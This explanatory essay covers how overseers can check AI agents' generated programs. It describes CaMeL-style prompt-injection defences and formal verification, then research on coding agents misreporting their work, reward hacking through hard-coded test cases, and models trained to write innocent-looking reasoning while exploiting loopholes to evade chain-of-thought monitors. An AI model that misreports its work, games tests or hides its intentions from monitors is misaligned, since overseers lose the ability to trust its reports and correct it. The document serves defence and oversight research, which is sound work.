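Unlike a camera's errors, misleading text in an email can be deliberate. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, hoping that the model will follow them. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, limits what such text can affect without changing the model.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the system with a small program that finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and writes to Bob. With simpler names, it is:

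```python
messages = read_channel("general")
address = ask_reader(f"Find Bob's address in {messages}", EmailAddress)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

CaMeL handles the request like this:

1. A *privileged* model receives the user's request and writes the program. It never sees the chat messages.
2. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program. It accepts only part of Python and leaves out features such as unrestricted `while` loops. When the first line fetches the messages, the interpreter labels them with their source and with who may read them.
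3. The second line passes the messages to a *quarantined* model, which cannot call any tools. It has to return a value of a fixed type, here an email address, and the interpreter labels the address as coming from the chat channel.
4. Before the third line sends anything, the interpreter applies the rule for that tool. The rule is an ordinary Python function that looks at the call, its values and their labels, and then allows or denies the call.

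Suppose an attacker posts a message in the channel telling the agent to forward all its files. The message reaches only the quarantined model, which can't forward anything, and the program has already been written. A cleverer attacker might post a false address for Bob. The program would then use the wrong address, and only the label would show that it came from a channel where anyone can write. A rule against sending messages to such addresses would stop this attack, but it would also stop the program when the address is correct.

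CaMeL calls its quarantined model while the program runs. If the same model also wrote the program, CaMeL would not be causally complete, because the quarantined calls would be a side channel. That channel would be narrow, since each call can affect only one labelled value of a known type.

The usual test for such defences is AgentDojo, a collection of agent tasks with prompt injections. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completes 67% of the tasks, while *ConfGuard* reports 77% for CaMeL. The two figures may come from different versions of CaMeL's evaluation. Tallam and Miller, who work at a security company, think many of the failures occur because CaMeL's default rules treat all untrusted data as equally risky.

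They also describe drawbacks. They estimate that the second model roughly doubles the number of model calls. At GPT-4's speed, a program that has the quarantined model read ten emails could take more than ten seconds. Someone also has to write and maintain a rule for each tool, which is a lot of work in a company with hundreds of tools. They suggest strict rules only for actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders, such as payments, and a quick confirmation for changes to the user's own files. Asking fewer questions would probably also reduce approval fatigue.

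CaMeL controls the values that a program passes to tools, but private information can still escape indirectly, for example through the timing of a run. CaMeL also trusts the user's request, so it offers no protection if an attacker tricks the user into pasting in a harmful one. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports further gaps in CaMeL's defences and presents a similar system whose interpreter has a formal proof of correctness. In tests of an agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, some kinds of task required weaker rules. The system's language forces the programmer to mark each of these exceptions, so an overseer can find them.

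### Checking every path before the first call

CaMeL applies its rules one call at a time, so a program may do a lot of work before it reaches a forbidden call. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that helps a company's security team and may disconnect a computer from the network only after the incident response team has approved. If the program doesn't request approval, CaMeL stops it only at the last step, after a long and expensive analysis.

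Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program first. It converts the program into a finite-state machine, a map of the points the program can reach and the possible steps between them. A *model checker*, a tool that examines every path through such a map, then tests rules like

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{isolated} \Rightarrow \text{approved})$$

where **A** means "on every path" and **G** means "at every point". In words, the computer is never cut off without approval. The system can also test whether every ticket that the agent opens is eventually closed. CaMeL's own rules cannot easily express this, because no single call breaks it.

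If the program fails the check, the model checker returns a path that breaks the rule. CaMeLoT describes this path in ordinary language, and the privileged model repairs the program. In the security example, the privileged model could add a step that asks for approval.

CaMeLoT gets around Rice's theorem by simplifying loops. On its map, a loop may run any number of times, whatever the real program would do, so the check can reject a safe program because of a path that could never occur. The simplification does not make the check miss violations. The map also leaves out most values, such as the amount of a payment, so CaMeL still has to check those while the program runs.

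### A guard with a proof

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, proved something about a guard that checks an agent's actions, and left the agent's own programs unproved. A user states a rule in ordinary language, for example that the agent must not email anyone outside the company. A language model then writes a Python function that allows or denies an action, along with formal constraints on that function. A further step finds ambiguities in the rule and asks the user about them, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. The system tests the function and finally passes it to Nagini, a program verifier for Python, which tries to prove

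$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\; p \;\{C_{\text{post}}\}$$

This means if the conditions $C_{\text{pre}}$ are true before the function $p$ runs, the conditions $C_{\text{post}}$ are true afterwards. For the email rule, $C_{\text{post}}$ could be that the function returns "allow" only if every recipient has a company address. If the proof fails, the model revises the function or the constraints and tries again.

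The researchers tested VeriGuard with four models on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents. On average, 50% to 64% of the attacks succeeded without a defence, depending on the model, and none succeeded with VeriGuard. A much simpler guardrail, which just asked a language model whether an action broke the rule, also stopped every attack. But VeriGuard interfered less with legitimate work, so agents completed 13 to 23 percentage points more of their tasks than with the simpler guardrail. In the researchers' breakdown, earlier steps had already stopped every attack before the proof was added, so this test cannot show how much the proof contributed to security.

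VeriGuard's results also depended on how it responded to a violation. When it ended the task after an attack, agents completed nothing. When it only warned the agent and asked for a new plan, agents completed 62% of their tasks, but 12% of the attacks succeeded. When it blocked the suspicious tool call and asked for a new plan, agents completed 63% of their tasks and no attacks succeeded.

The proof depends on a language model doing two things correctly. It has to translate the user's rule into the right constraints, which the researchers say the user must check by hand. Before each action, a model also has to read the agent's output and fill in the function's arguments, such as the list of recipients. An example in VeriGuard's prompt shows how this second step can go wrong. The agent's text names one recipient by email address and another only as Dona Jhonson, yet the example's answer lists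 `dona@example.com`, which appears nowhere in the text. Even a guard that works correctly would then be checking an invented address.

### A solver for robot programs

In *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a specification of the task and then a program to control the robot. An SMT solver, software that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together, checks for conflicts between the program and the specification, such as a wrong argument in a call. The model repairs the program until the solver finds none.

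The system then checks the program's skills, such as opening a drawer, one at a time. A planning program scores each skill 1 if its preconditions hold, based on what the robot has observed so far, and 0 if they don't. A small language model estimates how plausible the skill is in this situation. The system multiplies the two scores, and if the result is too low, it writes a short exploratory program, for example to find out whether the drawer is locked. That program has to pass the same checks before it runs.

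The researchers tried this on a real robot arm with some information missing at the start:

| Method | Tasks completed | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Code as Policies | 10.6% | 53 |
| Code as Policies with review by a language model | 10.6% | 29 |
| Ahn and colleagues' system | 57.5% | 7 |
| The same system with all the information | 68.8% | 6 |

The solver probably accounts for little of the improvement. In a simulator, the researchers also tested Code as Policies with a similar solver but without the exploration. When more than half of the essential information was missing, average success over the four types of task was 17.5% for plain Code as Policies, 22.5% with the solver and about 61% for the full system. A solver can find a contradiction between a program and a specification, but it can't discover missing facts, such as whether a drawer is locked.

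The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model, but the full system also helped stronger models. With OpenAI's o3, it raised success on long simulated tasks from 45% to 75%.

The checks establish that the program agrees with the specification and that each skill's preconditions fit the observations. They assume that the observations are right, that the engineers' list of skills, preconditions and effects is accurate, and that the specification matches what the person wanted. The last assumption is weak because the same model writes both the specification and the program. If the model misidentifies the mug the person means, it will probably make the same mistake in both, and the solver will find no conflict. Even with all the information, the robot took six irreversible actions.

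A developer could add the marked zone to this system as a precondition, so that the planner rejects any skill that would take the robot there. The planner would then rely on the observed position of the tape, so it would have the same weakness as the corridor proof.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Formal proofs about ordinary software used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs. Claude, Anthropic's model, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

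The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, because there are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ different files of just under 64 megabytes. Claude turned existing tests into statements about every input and then proved them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

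The proofs concern the compiled machine code, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct. They rely on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Most laptops and servers use other types of processor, so they run different machine code from that in the proofs. A Ukrainian news report, РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, adds that the proofs cover only programs that do one thing at a time and have all their libraries built in.

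"Does not crash" is also a weak guarantee, since an image library that returned a black square for every picture would satisfy it. Still, trying to prove it uncovered bugs that tests had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude fixed the bugs and proved that the corrected versions do not crash.

If an agent's program passes a downloaded image to a decoder that has been proved memory-safe, and uses the decoder in the way the proof covers, the overseer does not have to worry that the image will corrupt memory. The proof does not establish whether the agent should have downloaded the image.

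### What people still have to read

Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs for the 123 libraries are far too long for anyone to read. Nobody needs to read them, because a program called Rocq checked every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this kind of checking makes proofs an ideal job for language models, because if a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code.

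With a proof, the overseer can skip the program but has to examine the specification, the checker and the model of the world.

**The specification.** The specification for the marked zone is one line, but someone has to think of it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 source code with 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the software was supposed to follow. When the model tried to prove informally that the code was correct, it found all 21 bugs if it was told the rule, but only 8 if it had to work out the rule itself. The researchers could pick the right rules because they already knew the bugs, whereas an overseer has to choose rules without that knowledge. As Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*, designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people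 use the software.

The agent must also be unable to change the specification, or it could prove an easier statement instead. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026), a blog post on AI-written proofs, recommends keeping the statements in a separate folder and using a tool to confirm that the finished proofs match them. An overseer can also test a specification with programs that should fail. If someone raises the corridor program's limit from 4.4 to 5.4 and the checker still accepts the program, the specification or one of its assumptions is wrong.

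A proof checker can rely on a small core, called a kernel, that verifies each step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes this design in Lean, the language of the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. More complicated checkers deserve less trust. Anthropic's researchers found previously unknown flaws in the Rust compiler, which checks types and memory use, and in the Linux eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs may run inside the operating system's core.

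The **model of the world** includes the 0.52 metres in the corridor proof, the list of preconditions for a robot's skills, and the position of the tape. A proof checker can't measure these things, so people must measure them, and do so again when a wheel wears down or someone moves the tape.

Checking saves work when many programs share the same rules. Let $R$ be the time it takes to read one program, $S$ the time it takes to prepare the specification and the model of the world, and $c$ the time an overseer still spends on each program, mostly on false alarms. Preparing a specification takes less time overall than reading if the number of programs $n$ satisfies

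$$n > \frac{S}{R - c}$$

Suppose a careful reading of one program takes 12 minutes, while checking programs against rules takes 10 hours of preparation and then 2 minutes per program. After 60 programs, checking takes less total time than reading. A warehouse robot that writes a new program for every order might reach that number in a day. By the formula, checking also has an advantage when programs are very long, provided that the rules stay short.

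Writing a specification for a single short program can take as much work as writing the program. A precise statement of "put the blue cup to the left of the plate" is hardly shorter than the code that does it, and the code is easier to read. Some rules, such as "don't break anything valuable", are also too vague to formalise. An overseer could use proofs or run-time checks for fixed limits, such as those on zones, speeds and payments, and read the parts of the program that determine what counts as valuable.

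## What the program shows about the model's reasons and beliefs

A program can pass every check and still leave an overseer wondering why the model wrote it. Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to clear the table, and the model writes this, with weights in kilograms and heights in metres:

```python
cup = locate("blue cup")
if weigh(cup) < 0.4:
    place(cup, "shelf", height=1.8)
```

The overseer may want to know what the robot will do, what the model takes to be true, and why it chose this action.

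A reader can answer the first question from the program. If the cup weighs less than 400 grams, the robot puts it on a shelf 1.8 metres up. Otherwise, it leaves the cup where it is.

The program provides only limited evidence of the model's beliefs. A model that writes 1.8 presumably assumes there is a shelf at that height. The 0.4 is harder to interpret. The model may assume that a heavier cup is full, or that the arm can't lift more than 400 grams. It may also have copied the number from an example in its prompt. Missing lines are ambiguous too. The program doesn't check whether the shelf has room, perhaps because the model assumed it does or never considered the question. Calling these assumptions beliefs means only that what the model writes depends on them.

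The third question stays open because several aims could produce the same three lines and the same robot movements. The model may be clearing the table as asked, keeping the cup away from a child, or hiding it from its owner. Or training may have taught it to satisfy a camera that sees only the table.

### Different aims, same program

An agent plans by combining a goal with a world model, its picture of how its surroundings work, to produce a policy. *General agents contain world models* (2025) notes that existing methods infer the goal from a policy and a world model, and shows that the world model can be inferred from a policy and a goal. A generated program gives the overseer only the policy. If they know that the goal is to avoid spilling coffee, they can read the 0.4 in the program as a test for a full cup. If they know neither the goal nor the world model, they can't determine either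 from the program alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove how little the policy settles. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy $\pi$:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true. The proof is short, because a planner can ignore $R$ and always produce $\pi$. A more troubling case reverses both parts. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward function what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

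$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

An agent that competently tries to put the cup out of reach writes the same program as an agent that wants the cup within reach but has its beliefs about how to get it there backwards.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the second one, even though it sounds absurd. The reversed pair is about as simple as the original, and some absurd pairs are simpler than the sensible one. This part of the argument depends on the language used to measure simplicity.

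Their paper is about inferring what people want, but its proof applies to any policy. The proof assumes the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, which is the most that reading a program could ever provide. To infer more than behavior, the overseer needs assumptions that don't come from the program, such as that the model is competent and isn't working against itself.

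With those assumptions, a program can be very revealing. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, built a training environment in which a model sees two tests for a function, while a third stays hidden. The reward depends only on the two visible tests. Suppose the task is to double a number, and the visible tests use 3 and 5:

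```python
def double(x):
    if x == 3: return 6
    if x == 5: return 10
```

A competent model has little reason to write this except to pass the two tests. Whatever its reason, the overseer can see that the function is useless for 4.

### What agents report about their work

The program controls what the robot does, but it doesn't state the model's motives. The overseer could also ask the model for its reasons, though the answer could be false without changing what the robot does.

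Coding agents often misreport their work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that agents had written for developers. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the agent's records supported. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69% overstated how much the agent had achieved.

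In one case, a user reported that a database was missing tables. The agent added calls to a function that was supposed to create them and reported that this "ensures tables exist". But the function discarded all the database code it received because each piece began with a comment, so the user got the same errors after restarting the server. The agent had changed the code, but a reader who followed the new calls into the function could have found the mistake before the restart.

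Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found a much lower rate, with only 406 of 23,247 pull requests by agents (1.7%) having descriptions that differed strongly from the code. The two results are compatible because Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported claim, including claims about tests and deployments. The most common problem that Gong and colleagues found was also a claim of work that the agent had not done.

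Researchers can use an agent's records to detect a false claim about its work without guessing at its intentions. For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had twelve models review sets of files in 1,140 runs. They counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the model. In 68% of runs, the agent missed at least one file. In 53% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects the researchers had planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

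An overseer who saves an agent's programs and their results can make the same comparison, and software can do much of the comparing. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a list of typical reporting errors and had it compare reports with the preceding records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they only asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%.

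These comparisons cover what the agent did but not why. If an agent reports that it put the cup on the shelf to protect a child, the overseer can confirm from the program that it put the cup there, but not that it did so to protect the child.

### When every line runs and the task still fails

Claims of success are harder to check against a program, because success also depends on the world. Lyu and colleagues used the robot test CodeActionBench to measure how often agents get such claims wrong. They tested nine configurations, each a model and the software around it. Each configuration tried all 25 tasks three times, for a total of 675 attempts. The tasks include stacking bowls, opening a microwave and passing a microphone from one hand to the other.

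The robot has cameras on its head and wrists but no depth sensor, and no function returns an object's position. The agent has to pick out points in the images and calculate where things are. Its calls and movement time are also limited. Success rates ranged from 2.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 73.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The four most successful configurations made 86% to 93% of their calls by submitting programs, and the other five made 16% to 35% that way.

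To end an attempt, the agent calls `done` with a report and a yes-or-no claim of success. A hidden verifier then checks the true state of the simulated scene and never tells the agent the result. The three best configurations did as follows, with Claude Opus 5 running both in the researchers' own software and in Claude Code:

| Configuration | True success claims | False success claims | Failed attempts | Share of success claims that were true |
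|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (Codex CLI) | 54 | 3 | 20 | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5 (researchers' software) | 36 | 13 | 38 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 30 | 11 | 41 | 73% |

Many failed attempts ended with no claim, often because the agent had run out of calls or time. Gemini 3.6 Flash made 37 explicit claims, and 19 of them were false claims of success. It used programs for 87% of its calls, so writing programs doesn't by itself make an agent good at judging the results.

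The recorded program could not show whether a task had succeeded, because the record of movements only showed where the robot's hand went. For example, a program might close the gripper on a slice of bread, move it over a skillet and open the gripper. If the bread slips out on the way and lands on the table, the interpreter can still run every line and the robot can still complete every movement. The program can check whether the fingers are touching something, but not what they are touching.

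The researchers found that in 122 of the 491 failures, the hand reached the right region, but the robot did not complete the step there or later undid it. In another 77, they could not confirm that the robot ever had control of the object. For 21 of the tasks, the verifier checks the scene when the attempt ends, so a careless last movement can turn a success into a failure.

When the agent falsely claims success, it may have misread an image rather than lied, since it never saw the verdict. Its programs can help an overseer find the mistaken belief. For example, one of the robot's functions estimates the distance to an object from the object's size, which the agent has to supply. If a program gives a can's height as 12 centimetres, the overseer can measure the can. If the agent had guessed the distance without writing down a size, the overseer would have no stated size to check.

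### The consciousness prior

In *The Consciousness Prior*, Bengio (2017) proposed a bottleneck inside a neural network that resembles the one a program creates. A prior is an assumption, built into a learning system, about what good solutions look like. Bengio's assumption is that useful thoughts, such as "the cup is full", combine only a few concepts. "Consciousness" here means only being aware of something at a given moment.

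In the proposal, a network has a large internal state $h_t$ at time $t$. An attention mechanism $C$ picks a few elements from it to form a much smaller conscious state $c_t$:

$$c_t = C(h_t, c_{t-1}, z_t)$$

The previous conscious state $c_{t-1}$ provides context, and the random noise $z_t$ lets attention move to different things. The conscious state can guide an action, and a further network $U$ can turn it into words $u_t$:

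$$u_t = U(c_t, u_{t-1})$$

The survey *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) traces the idea partly to global workspace theory, a leading scientific account of consciousness. It describes the conscious state as a bottleneck that keeps relevant information and filters out distractions.

Generated code provides one part of this proposal, the readable bottleneck between the model and the action. Bengio expects a sentence to lose some of the content of the thought, so an action guided by $c_t$ could depend on something the sentence leaves out. Generated code goes further in this respect, because if a program is the only route to action, the action can't depend on a thought the model left out of the program.

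But $c_t$ is supposed to be what the system is considering while it decides, and a program is the result of the decision. Very different thoughts could lead to the three lines about the cup. The program also doesn't have to be small, since 45 lines have room for a neural network. Bengio's paper proposes a theory and simple experiments but reports no results, so it provides no evidence that such a network would have thoughts people could read.

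Bengio's proposal also includes a *verifier network*, which is useful to an overseer because it compares an earlier thought with a later state to estimate whether the thought was true. A developer can do this with ordinary code by having the program record what it expects, such as a shelf at 1.8 metres, and comparing that with measurements after the run. This tests the model's beliefs, but not its motives.

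### Monitors that read the reasoning

A model's chain-of-thought is closer to Bengio's sentences than code is. A *monitor*, usually another model, can read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a monitor that could read the reasoning caught far more cheating on coding tasks than one that saw only actions and outputs.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in models that pass their input through the same layers several times. Monitors that saw only the final answer did much worse than those that read the reasoning. Some prompts included a cue that could influence the answer. In several examples, the reasoning linked the answer to the cue, but the final answer didn't mention this, even though the instructions asked for a brief explanation. The researchers picked these examples as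 illustrations and don't treat them as evidence of deliberate concealment.

Anwar and colleagues worked out when reading the reasoning can help. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the reasoning, $O$ the output and $Y$ the property that the monitor is looking for, such as whether the code cheats on its tests. Let $\delta$ be the gain in accuracy when an ideal monitor reads the reasoning as well as the prompt. Then

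$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z \mid X)}$$

where $I(Y;Z \mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about $Y$ to someone who already knows the prompt. If it reveals nothing, reading it can't help. The reasoning must also carry information about the output, but that isn't enough. It might reveal which variable names the code will use and nothing about cheating.

In this framework, $Y$, such as whether the code cheats, depends only on the prompt and the output, so a perfect reader of the program would not need the reasoning to determine it. Real readers miss things, and the reasoning can help them find the relevant lines. The same output can come from several motives, so the reasoning may be the only text that offers evidence of the model's motive.

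However, nothing guarantees that the reasoning a model writes is its actual reason for acting. A model that plans to hide the cup might write that the owner won't look on the top shelf, which would alarm an overseer. It might instead write that the table needs clearing and then produce the same program.

Training can teach a model to do this. In another of Anwar and colleagues' environments, a model worked on hard mathematics problems, and any negative answer earned the same reward as a correct one. The model also earned a reward when a monitor found nothing suspicious in its reasoning. It learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then exploit the loophole by giving a negative answer. Adding a reward for reasoning that helped predict the answer reduced the cheating. The researchers also found that reasoning can become misleading when training does nothing to discourage this.

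*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in models trained on flawed rewards. The models either wrote reasoning that followed the rules or wrote very little, and then cheated in the output. A more capable monitor helped only slightly, because the reasoning didn't contain the evidence. Monitors did well when the reasoning was long and included a draft of the final answer. But an overseer of generated programs can read the final version anyway, so this more reliable kind of reasoning adds the least. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends testing separately whether the reasoning matches the output, since a model can plan a safe response and produce a harmful one.

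Some of the newest models also reveal less in their reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that the model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind also described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning is still legible. Code has an advantage here because a model that can act only through a program has to write that program even when it writes no reasoning.

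Suspicious reasoning is therefore a good reason for an overseer to stop the program and investigate, but the overseer should still read the program when the reasoning looks innocent. Developers should also be careful about penalising suspicious reasoning in training because, as Davies and Bearman warn, models may learn to hide their intentions without changing their behaviour.

Davies and Bearman also recommend that developers publish how much better a monitor performs when it has access to the reasoning. A developer of a code-writing agent could measure this by planting known violations, giving one monitor only the programs and another both the programs and the reasoning, and comparing how many violations each finds.

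### Comments and names

Comments bring some of the model's explanation into the program itself. The cup program might have two:

```python
# keep it away from the child
cup = locate("blue cup")
if weigh(cup) < 0.4:  # only if it is empty
    place(cup, "shelf", height=1.8)
```

The first comment gives a motive, which nothing in the code can confirm. The second explains the 0.4 with an assumption that an overseer can test by weighing an empty cup. The robot would move the same way even if either comment were false.

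Researchers distinguish "what" comments, which describe what the code does, from "why" comments, which explain a choice. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, found that models differ widely in how much they comment. Two models solved 81.0% and 81.5% of the problems in a programming test, but comments made up 0.1% of the first model's output and 71.4% of the second's. Among models that solved about 60%, the share of comment lines that explained a choice ranged from 18% to 41%. A lack of explanations is therefore weak evidence of poor work or a hidden motive.

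To measure how much comments affect the code that follows them, Pan and colleagues put comments written by stronger models at the start of weaker models' solutions. Comments from correct solutions raised the success rate by 17 percentage points on average, and comments about a different problem lowered it by 21. They also tested correct comments with one part changed, for example to name the wrong algorithm. One model solved 54% of the problems without added comments, 71% with correct ones and 48% with the altered ones.

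The experiment shows that models follow comments, so a comment at the top of a program may be one of the causes of the code below it, though a comment at the end comes too late to have affected the code above. But other models wrote the comments in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether a model's own "why" comment gives its real reason.

Pan and colleagues cite 2024 research by Kang and colleagues that found many inaccurate comments in model-written code. Yang and colleagues mention a study in which a programmer relied on a comment describing behaviour the code did not have.

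A model that reviews programs can also be misled by their comments. *CodeCrash* (2025) asked models to predict the output of code that contained misleading comments. The models readily accepted plausible comments, especially when they found the problem hard, though larger and newer models were less easily misled.

Misleading names have a similar effect. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, took the variable and function names from one program and put them into an unrelated one. The second program still did the same thing, but models' descriptions of it shifted towards what the new names suggested. Changes to the prompt and extra training did not remove the effect. The models were old, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so current ones may do better. Shen and colleagues also cite research in which familiar-looking but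 misleading code gave human programmers a false first impression.

A developer can test for this by having a reviewing model describe each program twice, once as written and once without comments and with neutral names such as `var1`. If the robot stores a cup in the first description but throws an object away in the second, a person should look at the code. The second description will usually be less accurate overall, because good names help models, so it is useful mainly for comparison.

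Turning a comment into code is safer still. If the program calls `is_empty(cup)` instead of comparing a weight with 0.4, the assumption that the cup is empty becomes a condition the robot has to check. A motive can also become a rule about the result. If the cup has to stay away from a child, the system can reject any shelf the child could reach, although the overseer still won't know why the model chose the top shelf.
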